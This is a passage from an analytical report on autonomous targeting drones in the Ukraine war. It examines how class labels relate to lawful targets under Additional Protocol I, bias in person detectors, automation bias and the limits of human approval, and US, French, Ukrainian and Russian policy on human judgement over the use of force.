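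The flight failure may be partly due to how the weapon was tested. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia since May.

### Whether it was the first such case

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the July strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Yet CSIS had written in April that Russia was still using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

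Both statements can be true, because "casualties" includes the wounded and Bondar was talking about deaths. According to The Insider, there had been no earlier reports of deaths from Russian drones that chose their own targets. The evidence for the two attacks also differs. CSIS describes how the drones behaved in the May 2025 attack, at a time when V2Us still carried modems, while investigators of the July strike had readable code and drones without antennas. This is only the most plausible reading, as neither CSIS nor Bondar appears to have explained the difference publicly.

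Her claim is also narrower than many headlines. It covers only civilians killed by Russian drones, so it does not conflict with Kokhanovskyy's account of Russian soldiers killed in 2024 or with the possibility that a Kargu-2 killed someone in Libya. The word "documented" limits it further, because an autonomous drone may have killed civilians earlier without anyone recovering enough wreckage to show that it was autonomous.

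Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has since told the New York Times that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks, but this is weak evidence that nobody died, because weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, as Small Wars Journal points out. Ukrainian investigators also cannot examine the wreckage in Crimea as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Russia can, but like Ukraine in Zaporizhzhia, it would be describing an enemy's weapon.

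## What a class label leaves open about a lawful target

A correct label does not make an attack lawful. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone may have recognised a propane tank correctly, and the attack could still have broken the law of armed conflict. A class label describes what an object looks like, but whether attacking it is lawful often depends on what people use it for, who is near it and what they are doing.

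The main written rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not a party but accepts the basic rules as customary law.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of *distinction*, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

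A class label can be good evidence of an object's nature, because an object such as a tank is recognisable by its appearance. It is much weaker evidence of whether the object's location, use or purpose makes it a military objective. A bridge can become one through its location, a school through its use as a barracks, and an empty hotel through its purpose, if an army plans to move in. The school or hotel may look the same from the air throughout. The military advantage of an attack also changes with time, since attacking a tank that is already burnt out gains nothing.

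Some classes are too broad even to establish an object's nature. A weapon with only the merged "vehicle" class that Liezenga and colleagues used in their comparison could not tell a bus from a tank.

*Proportionality* applies even when the target is a military objective. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The label "truck" with a score of 0.9 indicates neither the military advantage of destroying the truck nor the likely harm to civilians. The truck may be empty or carrying ammunition that a front-line unit needs tonight, and it may be on a deserted track or beside a bus queue. Software could try to count the people nearby, but small detectors often miss people in scrub or shade, and cameras can't show how many people are inside a building.

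*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon that simply picks the detection with the highest confidence score does not compare the danger to civilians, so it may pick a truck parked in a village square because that truck is in the clearest view.

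The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once a drone without a radio link has left, its crew cannot see what it films. The software could break off the attack by itself, but only in response to conditions that its designers have built it to detect.

### A tank

A tank is the easiest case, because armies build tanks for war. An army may normally attack an enemy tank even when it is parked and empty. A user can therefore learn most of what they need to know about the object from the label "tank", but the label gives no information about the crew.

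Under Article 41, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers prisoners, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves. The protection lasts only as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Suppose the crew has climbed out and is standing beside the tank with raised hands. The empty tank probably remains a military objective, because the enemy could use it again, but an explosion would kill the crew. A pilot watching the video would have a reason to wait, but a system that detects only tanks would give the tank much the same score as before. Engineers could add a class for people with raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by waving a cloth, by radio or by following instructions from a loudspeaker.

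Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or "should" recognise in the circumstances, as being out of the fight. It is unclear how to apply "should" when no person is observing the target. If the test is what a soldier at the scene would have recognised, a strike on the surrendering crew breaks the rule. If it is what the weapon's camera and software could detect, an army with a worse camera could justify the strike more easily, which is very unlikely to be the purpose of the rule.

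### A pickup truck

A pickup truck is normally a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if soldiers use it to carry ammunition to a gun. If there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is in military use, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The protocol's examples are places of worship, homes and schools, so lawyers might argue over whether the presumption covers a pickup. Either way, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

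A detector can help when military use leaves a visible trace. With enough labelled pictures, it could probably distinguish a pickup with a machine gun on the back from an ordinary one, but it cannot detect shells under a tarpaulin. Better evidence of military use may come from watching where the truck stops or listening to the enemy's radio, but both take longer than the few seconds a drone has during its approach.

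An army could add a location to the target profile and attack any vehicle in a given zone. Some Russian drone units already describe their targets this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One unit near Kherson warned residents not to travel by car or bicycle and claimed that "any vehicle" in the area was a legitimate target. The institute considers such blanket warnings inconsistent with the law. For a vehicle's location to make it a military objective, that location has to contribute to military action, and a family car doesn't meet this condition just by entering a zone.

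The institute also collected Ukrainian officials' reports of piloted FPV drones striking civilian targets between August and December 2025. Its regional counts total 117 strikes, mostly on vehicles on roads, including cars, buses and motorcycles. The officials represent one side in the war, and the institute describes the collection as a sample, but it is good evidence that many civilians still drive near the front on roads that the army also uses. Their vehicles would match a weapon's target profile of "vehicle, in this zone".

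### A fuel tank or a petrol station

Fuel tanks look alike whether they supply an armoured brigade or heat a block of flats. An army's fuel depot is a military objective, but a petrol station that serves only civilians is not. A petrol station where army trucks regularly fill up may be a military objective if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because of what an attack could release, but not to petrol stations, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

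Fuel tanks stay in one place, so people can study a petrol station for days before an attack, find out who uses it and estimate what an explosion would do to nearby buildings. This makes the tanks easier to assess than a moving truck, but the attacker loses some of this advantage by leaving the final choice of target to a classifier. Even if someone has checked the tanks at the station, the label "propane tank" also fits the one behind a nearby house.

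The operators of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia knew which station they were sending it to. Tom's Hardware mentions no military use of the station, and without such use it was not a lawful target. Even if army vehicles filled up there, the apartment building next to it would have counted heavily in the proportionality assessment. In the opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That fairly describes the software's part in the attack, but the operators could have worked out who lived and walked near the station without knowing which tank the drone would choose.

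### A person

The class "person" leaves the most open because it covers soldiers, nurses and children, and only the soldiers are normally lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one. In situations where a fighter cannot do this, the protocol lets him keep his combatant status if he carries his weapon openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him moving up to launch an attack. A man in jeans with a rifle may therefore be a fighter, a hunter or a farmer guarding his animals.

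Bruun and Bo (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that developers who want to find fighters without uniforms have to rely on assumptions about how enemies behave. They give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them too. Another system might treat groups of armed men as targets in a place where people carry rifles at festivals. A SIPRI background paper (2024) points to an older form of the problem in drone warfare, the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. An image model could easily learn this assumption if annotators label every man near the front as "infantry".

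A uniform only partly settles whether a soldier is a lawful target, because wounded and surrendering soldiers still wear one. A soldier lying motionless in a field may be unconscious, asleep or waiting in ambush. Only the unconscious soldier is protected, but all three may look the same in a single frame from above. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) raises this difficulty. It also mentions a human-controlled drone that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier in the war in Ukraine, so having a human operator doesn't guarantee that wounded soldiers are spared either.

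Military medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. They often wear the same uniform as the soldiers around them, sometimes with a red cross on the arm. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a cross 10 centimetres wide fills a single pixel. A cross a metre wide on the roof of an ambulance fills about 10 by 10 pixels. Software is therefore more likely to recognise marked vehicles than marked people.

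Hinck and colleagues point out that most protected people carry no emblem. They propose that hospitals send out radar and radio signals that an approaching weapon could check against a database. Because wounded soldiers can't carry the transmitters, they also suggest putting radio tags in every portable weapon in the world, so that an autonomous weapon would spare anyone without a tag. They acknowledge that every country and manufacturer would have to cooperate. Soldiers would also have a reason to remove the tags, since doing so would protect them from attack by these weapons. No army appears to have adopted the idea.

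### People who are rare in the training pictures

A detector may also miss a person entirely, and it may miss people in some groups more often than others. Nearly all the published measurements come from research on driverless cars and traffic cameras. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four image sets and found a miss rate 20.14 per cent higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. In most of the tests, men and women were missed at about the same rate, but seven of the eight detectors missed women more often in pictures taken at night.

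Those detectors are now several years old, and children may be harder to find partly because they are smaller in the picture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates in more detail, by the position of the legs and elbows, the direction the body faces and which joints are hidden. It also analyses how far a person's height in the picture affects the differences. Posture matters a good deal for weapons, because wounded people lie down and street pictures show few pedestrians in that position.

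Wheelchairs, walking frames and canes seldom have their own labels in public image sets. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), one of the specialised sets has more than 17,000 pictures, all from indoor settings such as hospitals. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau therefore filmed volunteers with mobility aids in a Montreal car park. They trained seven detectors on some of the frames and tested them on others, scoring them by average precision from 0 to 100.

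The best score was 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 14.0 for people with canes. Wheelchair users were easier to recognise than pedestrians without aids once the detectors had been trained on enough pictures of them. This suggests that the main problem for wheelchair users is a lack of training pictures, which an army could fix. Canes are thin, and the detectors often labelled people with canes as pedestrians without aids. That error lowers the score even though the software has still detected a person.

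The results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The volunteers were graduate students who did not need the aids, and the team filmed them on a single day from a pole 4 metres high. The detector that did best on unobstructed people scored 57.1 on that group and 10.6 on people who were partly hidden. A drone's camera films from above at a much greater distance, often through trees.

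The effect of such errors depends on the weapon's task. If a drone attacks anything it labels "person", a child it misses is safer than an adult it detects. If the drone looks for people to call off an attack on a truck, the missed child is in more danger. In Bruun and Bo's example of the second case, software trained on few examples of wheelchairs fails to count wheelchair users near a target, so the attacker expects less civilian harm than the attack will cause.

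Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty, because the obligation to take constant care to spare civilians arguably means considering the whole population, including disabled people. The law also prohibits a party to a conflict from discriminating by race, religion or sex against people in its power, but it is less clear whether this applies to choosing targets. Collecting more representative pictures also has a drawback, since an army would have to film the local population more and store more information about it.

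### Choosing the area, the time and the class

An attack by class can still be lawful. An army can do much of the legal assessment before launch if it chooses a class whose members are nearly always military objectives, and a place and time where it expects few or no civilians. Bruun and Bo give the example of an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians, where bias is unlikely to cause harm. If a crew sent a drone for ten minutes over an evacuated training ground where scouts had just counted twelve tanks, little of the legal assessment would depend on the label "tank".

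Supporters of this argument can cite the wording of the law, which does not require certainty about every object because proportionality depends on the harm an attacker can expect and precautions depend on what is feasible. They can also note that a model's precision is higher where few of the vehicles are civilian.

The main objection is that conditions can change after launch. Outlook India mentions that civilians may arrive after the weapon is activated, and that someone who was a lawful target at launch may no longer be one when the weapon strikes. If the nearest inhabited village is 10 kilometres away, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour could reach the area in ten minutes, so the crew's last check may be out of date by then. For a munition that circles for an hour, the crew would have to account for every car within 60 kilometres.

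An attacker can partly answer this objection with a shorter search, a smaller area or a road block that stops civilian traffic. The choice of class also matters, because some kinds of target keep their legal status longer than others. A working enemy tank will almost certainly still be a military objective in an hour, while a soldier may surrender at any moment. The argument for attacks by class is therefore fairly strong for tanks, warships and air defence launchers in empty areas, weaker for pickups, and weakest for people.

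Readings of Article 51 of the protocol also differ on when the attacker has to know the target. The article prohibits attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". On one reading, an attack on any target of a given class complies because the weapon dives on one particular tank. On a stricter reading, the people who launch the weapon must already have a specific objective in mind, and "any tank in this valley" may be too vague. The wording fits both readings, and most of it dates from a time when the person who aimed the weapon also chose the target.

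### Whether the law allows a certain error rate

The protocol's rules on attacks use words such as "feasible", "doubt", "expected" and "excessive", and give no acceptable error rate. Somebody has to turn these words into a confidence threshold before the software can apply the rules. Even if the model's scores are well calibrated, the law doesn't settle whether a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is civilian amounts to "doubt".

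Lawyers usually judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake can therefore be lawful even if civilians die. Hitting a tank by luck does not make a reckless attack lawful. For an attack by class, the maker's figure for average accuracy would not be enough. A reasonable commander would presumably want to know the model's error rates in similar terrain, season and light, and roughly how many civilian vehicles to expect, and would need to know whether anyone had updated the model since its last test.

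The risk of hitting a civilian vehicle grows with repeated use. Suppose each drone strike has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a military vehicle and a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian one, independent of other strikes. A commander who launches one drone will probably not hit a civilian vehicle. Over 20 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one is about 64 per cent, and over 100 strikes the commander should expect about five such hits.

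It is unclear how the rules apply to these expected mistakes. A commander might count them as incidental harm and weigh them against the advantage of destroying 95 military vehicles. But proportionality concerns civilians harmed in attacks on military objectives, and in these five strikes the vehicle attacked is civilian. On that view, the proportionality test does not apply, and the commander's duty is to make the mistakes as rare as is feasible. This second reading seems closer to the text, because under the first an army could justify any number of mistaken strikes by destroying enough military targets.

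### Whether human performance is the right standard

Developers argue that self-targeting drones can identify objects more precisely in battle than a remote pilot can, according to International Business Times. No public test supports this. If it were true in a particular setting, an army would have some reason to prefer the software, because the rule on precautions requires attackers to choose the means that minimise civilian harm. A tired pilot with a broken video feed may be the worse choice under that rule.

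The standard the software has to meet depends on which people it is compared with. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV pilots can watch their targets in real time, which should help them spare civilians, but concludes that Russian pilots often attack civilians on purpose. A UN inquiry found that Russia's short-range drone strikes were part of a coordinated policy and amounted to crimes against humanity. A model that did better than those pilots would still meet only a very low standard. Commanders who want to hit civilians can also choose the model's target classes and search area to do so.

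One reason to demand more from software than from an average careful pilot is that drones running the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, while pilots' mistakes vary. A model might mislabel only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles overall and still mislabel nearly every ambulance of one type. Bruun and Bo add that the speed and scale of these systems leave people less time, if any, to notice such a pattern.

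The rules require whatever verification is feasible in the particular attack, which may mean using both a pilot and a model. They do not set a standard based on how an average pilot or model performs. If a crew has a working video link and a few seconds to look, it can feasibly check the software's choice, and a good test score does not obviously release the crew from doing so.

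## The dispute over human control

A few seconds of live video may be enough for an operator to notice a bus beside a tank, but not to find out who owns a pickup parked at a farm. Approving the target is only one of the decisions people make about a weapon with a trained model. They make most of the others earlier, when they have more time to think but know less about what the camera will see.

### What people can decide

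| Decision | Last chance to make it | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Class list | When someone installs the model | What each class covers, and which civilian objects the model confuses with it |
| Confidence threshold | Before launch | Error rates at that threshold in similar terrain, season and light |
| Search area | Before launch, or in flight while the radio link works | Who and what is in the area |
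| Duration of the search | Before launch, or in flight while the link works | How soon the situation there could change |
| Approval of the target | Seconds before the dive, in most cases | What the object is and who is near it |
| Abort | While a command can still arrive in time | What has changed since the approval |

Engineers can spend weeks on the class list and consult test images, but the crew that launches the weapon may see only the class names. A crew that selects "truck" cannot tell from the word whether the model puts fire engines in that class. The crew can make an informed choice only if someone has told them which civilian vehicles the model misclassifies as military.

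Choosing a good confidence threshold is harder still. A commander who raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 knows that the weapon will make fewer false reports and miss more targets, but needs test results from similar conditions to tell how many of each. If the model is badly overconfident, as the experimental US Air Force program was, even a high threshold may stop few of its mistakes.

Crews understand maps much better than confidence scores, so choosing the search area is probably the decision they can make best. That decision gets harder as weapons fly further. Bode and Watts give the Switchblade 300, a small American munition, a range of about 10 kilometres and 15 minutes in the air, and the Russian Lancet-3 a range of 40 kilometres and 40 minutes. A circle with a 10-kilometre radius covers about 314 square kilometres, and one with a 40-kilometre radius about 5,000. The Phoenix Ghost, another American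 munition, can stay in the air for up to six hours. A crew can set a much smaller area and a shorter search, but it has to know who lives and drives there and how long that will stay true.

Operators usually have only seconds to approve a strike. The Ukrainian ZIR kit recognises targets at 150 to 800 metres, according to its developer. A drone flying straight at the target at 30 metres per second covers 800 metres in about 27 seconds and 150 metres in 5. If the video arrives two or three seconds late, an operator whose drone is 150 metres away from the target has two or three seconds left. That may be enough to recognise a tank, but it leaves very little time to look for people under the trees and none to ask another unit about the vehicle. An operator who can make the drone circle has more time.

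The same delay limits the operator's ability to abort an attack. The drone travels 60 metres in two seconds, so if a child appears when the picture shows the target 50 metres away, the operator sees the child too late to abort. An operator cannot call off a drone that has no radio link, so the attack can be aborted only if the drone's software can break it off by itself.

### The 2023 study of loitering munitions

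Bode and Watts examined whether automation in loitering munitions had changed human control over targeting since the 1980s. Their catalogue covers 24 munitions from companies in ten countries, eight of them Israeli and four American. They chose a mix of established and newer makers, and included weapons used in combat and a few that never entered service. For each one, they recorded public information about automation in flight and targeting and about the operator's role. They used material from makers and defence ministries where they could, and press reports, other catalogues and social media for the rest. They added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

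All 24 munitions appear to have some automatic navigation. Makers or other sources say at least eight have software that recognises targets or objects, though Bode and Watts could not verify this. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, whereas the first loitering munitions attacked radars. Bode and Watts also sort the munitions by main target, but their totals of 8 anti-armour and 13 anti-personnel types don't match their lists, which contain 9 and 12.

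According to the study, the operator of the Harop, an Israeli munition with a camera, chooses where it waits, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off and try again with the same munition. The older Harpy homes in on radar signals and has no camera. It breaks off its attack automatically if the radar switches off, but it would not do so for a technician walking past the antenna, because it reacts only to the signal.

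Bode and Watts conclude that automation appears to have reduced the quality of human control, and that control over particular strikes may be "more nominal than meaningful". As they largely acknowledge, their catalogue is good evidence of what makers advertise but weak evidence of what crews do. In their account of the Kargu-2, for example, its maker, STM, promoted it in 2018 as an autonomous attack drone. After the UN report on Libya attracted worldwide attention in 2021, STM described the strike as entirely the operator's work and used the word "autonomous" only for navigation. Bode and Watts think the weapon's abilities probably did not change.

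The study therefore cannot establish how often operators refuse a target or how long they look at it. Bode and Watts infer a decline in human control from longer ranges, recognition software and problems already known from air defence. They also warned in 2023 that many munitions seemed able to attack without human approval, even if nobody used them that way. Ukraine has since recovered V2U drones with no means of contacting an operator, which supports that warning.

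### Whether an operator would catch a mistake

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. If it is strong, requiring an operator to approve every target may add little protection, because the operator approves wrong targets along with right ones. In *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Gulf News, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would make operators use their own judgement instead of acting as a "rubber stamp".

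Bode and Watts expect automation bias to be worst among crews close to the front, who have little time and may not understand the software's weaknesses. They point to the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot air defence batteries attacked friendly forces. That example concerns a different weapon, and they report no experiment on automation bias, so they give no figure for how often the crew of a loitering munition would approve a wrong suggestion.

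An experiment would have to count approvals of right and wrong suggestions separately. Suppose software suggests 100 vehicles as targets, of which 90 are military and 10 civilian. An attentive, cautious operator rejects 8 of the civilian vehicles and 9 of the military ones, which leaves 83 strikes, 2 of them on civilian vehicles. A tired operator who has learned to trust the software rejects one civilian vehicle and no military ones, which leaves 99 strikes, 9 of them on civilian vehicles. Both operators approved every strike, so both satisfy a rule that merely requires approval.

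The experiment would also need a control group that picks targets from the same footage without the software's suggestions. If this group chooses the civilian vehicles just as often, the errors come from the footage rather than the software's influence. Ideally, participants would be trained crews working under pressure, since students at a desk have more time and less to fear.

More accurate software could make the bias worse. Operators who see one wrong suggestion in ten learn what mistakes look like, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, they may go for months without seeing one. Armies could include wrong suggestions in training so that crews practise rejecting them.

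Human control also depends on how many weapons each operator supervises. Bode and Watts report a claim by WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate munition, that one person can effectively control up to ten at once. If each of the ten suggests a target once a minute, the operator has six seconds for each suggestion and no time for anything else. Bode and Watts call this cognitive overload. They add that automation can make an operator's job harder even when it reduces the number of tasks, because the operator now has to know what the software can and cannot do.

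### Arguments for letting the weapon choose

Jamming provides the most practical argument for letting weapons select their own targets. A weapon that needs human approval fails when the enemy cuts its link to the operator, and soldiers who depended on it may die. Lock-on solves part of this problem by letting the weapon pursue a target the operator has already selected. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank after losing contact with the operator who had selected it, according to Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon. Jamming therefore justifies letting the weapon select a target only when the crew loses the video feed before it can select one itself.

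Some targets also appear too briefly for a person to respond. Bode and Watts report that officials at the Israeli maker of the Mini Harpy told Janes it can attack fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. A radar that transmits for five seconds may be gone before an operator has looked at the picture and decided. This is a good argument for letting a weapon attack radars, missile launchers and incoming missiles without waiting for a person's decision. The argument is much weaker for a parked tank or a supply truck on a long road, which a munition can watch for several minutes.

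Whether people can review targets quickly enough can also depend on staffing. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds, in a campaign where AI helped to generate targets. If a careful review of each target took half an hour, 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large air force could find that many people, but a Ukrainian brigade short of soldiers might not be able to, and McAuliffe expects that autonomous drones would reduce the number of people needed.

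Human operators get tired, frightened and angry, and some attack civilians deliberately. Software doesn't take revenge, and engineers can test it on thousands of pictures before anyone uses it. Delegating decisions to software might therefore lead to fewer wrong strikes. No public test supports this for armed drones, and drones that share a model also share its mistakes. But the argument could still be right for particular targets, and its supporters can fairly ask opponents what evidence would change their minds.

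Loitering munitions can look better when compared with mortars or rockets than with a careful pilot, because a shell cannot wait for a bus to pass once it has been fired. Bode and Watts cite earlier research suggesting that loitering munitions may distinguish fighters from civilians better than such weapons do. They reply that a weapon searching for its own target adds a new uncertainty, because nobody knows where it will strike. The advantage over a mortar also comes from the munition's camera and time in the air, which an operator with a working link can use without leaving the choice of target to software.

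An enemy may not accept such limits. A British defence official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). If an enemy's drones keep working under jamming and one's own do not, insisting on human approval could lead to more deaths and perhaps lose the war. Opponents of delegation can reply that an army's duties towards civilians do not lapse when the enemy breaks the rules. They can also question how large the advantage is. McAuliffe writes that there are no reliable counts of drones with autonomous functions in Ukraine, and that they seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used. The public figures on hit rates mostly concern lock-on, so they are little help in judging what an army gains by letting software choose targets as well.

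### Arguments for keeping a person in the decision

According to the argument from unpredictability, the person who launches a weapon must foresee roughly what it will do in order to judge whether the attack is lawful. This becomes harder as the search covers a larger area or lasts longer, and Bode and Watts think it is hardest in towns, where the weapon's sensors are likely to pick up things its makers never tested the model on. Supporters of autonomy can answer that an army may restrict such weapons to small, empty areas. That works for some attacks, but several munitions in the catalogue are on sale for urban fighting.

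Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", Gulf News reports. His remark applies only indirectly to current loitering munitions, which run small detectors rather than the large general models Anthropic makes. Small detectors are easier to test but can take much less of a scene into account.

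An operator may know things the image doesn't show, such as that refugees use a certain road, that the village holds a market on Thursdays, or that a friendly unit moved forward an hour ago. But an operator who sees only a blurred rectangle labelled "truck" has no more context than the software. Human approval therefore helps most when the operator can consult maps, reports and other people, which is often difficult in the few seconds before impact.

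Responsibility is harder to settle. Suppose a drone destroys a school bus that its model labelled "truck", killing children. The crew relied on the maker's test results, the maker had tested the model on different roads, and the commander who chose the area had reports that civilians had left. Each may have acted reasonably, so a court might find nobody guilty. Opponents of autonomy call this a gap in responsibility. In Bode and Watts's terms, the weapon loosens the link between what a person intends and what happens.

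The usual view is that the commander who sends the weapon is responsible for it, as for an artillery barrage, and that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. This is convincing when the commander was reckless, for instance by sending a poorly tested model over a busy road, but less so when nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Punishing the commander would then be unfair, yet if nobody is punished, the victims have at most a claim against the state. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is guilty. The particular problem with letting a weapon select targets is that more people share in each decision and the weapon may leave no record. An army could reduce this problem by recording, before launch, who approved the model, the threshold and the area.

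Some people object to delegating the decision to kill to software, even if it makes no mistakes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned in August 2026 that the world is close to letting machines target humans autonomously, which they called crossing a "moral red line". On this view, someone who takes a life ought to recognise the victim as a human being and be able to hold back. Bode and Watts add that people do not always show mercy in war but there is always a chance they will, and that a weapon that strikes whatever matches its target profile removes that chance.

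Defenders of autonomous weapons can say that the machine decides nothing in a moral sense, because a person decided to kill soldiers in a certain valley and used the weapon as a tool. They can add that an artillery crew never sees its victims either, and that a soldier hit by a shell gets no chance of mercy. The objection still has some force, because an artillery crew aims at a place where it believes an enemy is, while the user of an autonomous weapon may have no particular people in mind. Lower error rates cannot settle this disagreement, which matters much less when the target is an unoccupied radar than when it is a person.

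### National policies in late 2026

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. According to the department's summary, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each target, since no autonomous weapon could then comply. A commander who chooses the class of target, the area and the time might meet the requirement. The word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much judgement a given weapon needs.

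The U.S. Department of Defense also requires that a weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions. For a classifier, this may matter as much as the phrase about judgement, because commanders cannot judge well without knowing its error rates in conditions like their own. The directive makes senior officials oversee development, testing and use, but the department has disclosed little about how it applies the rules to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

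On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, and AFP still gave the existing phrase as the American position in mid-November.

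Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. His letter stresses a military reason for human control, which is the danger to American troops and their allies. They would be among the first people near a weapon that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

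Congress may write the phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the department could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, but it could still decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

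Commentators also disagree about what the directive should cover. Its definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. CSIS wants the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, to count as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that recommends targets to people, which de Roucy-Rochegonde and Rickli also consider part of the problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead proposes tightening the existing terms, because people routinely confuse them.

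The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, arguing that war is changing faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and a memo of 30 November says it should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's deadlines cover staff, legal powers and a commander, but do not settle who approves a target.

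British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, Semafor reported on 1 June 2026, citing the Financial Times. France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP that the amount of control depends on the system and the situation, so the French phrase is about as flexible as the American one.

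Ukraine's written policy is stricter. Its defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception", McAuliffe writes in Salon. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described autonomous strikes in Crimea, and a test was reported near Bakhmut. Both are hard to reconcile with this rule, unless it allows exceptions for trials. Fedorov said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone it used in Crimea. But in January 2023, as digital transformation minister, he called weapons without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step", as Bode and Watts record. McAuliffe is cautious about the Bakhmut test because some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their own targets.

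Russian officials also speak of "human control", but in McAuliffe's account they stress the ability to alter a system, deactivate it or limit the types of target it may attack, and do not insist that a person verifies each target. By this standard, people could be said to control a V2U if they chose its target types before launch. But nobody can deactivate a V2U in flight if it has no radio link.

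## Rules that limit target types, and whether they can be checked

Requirements such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" restrict how people use a weapon but not what it may attack. Some governments and organisations want a treaty that also limits the types of target. Such a treaty might allow an army to let software choose among enemy tanks but not among people.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, so governments could add one on autonomous weapons. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

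### What the Red Cross proposes

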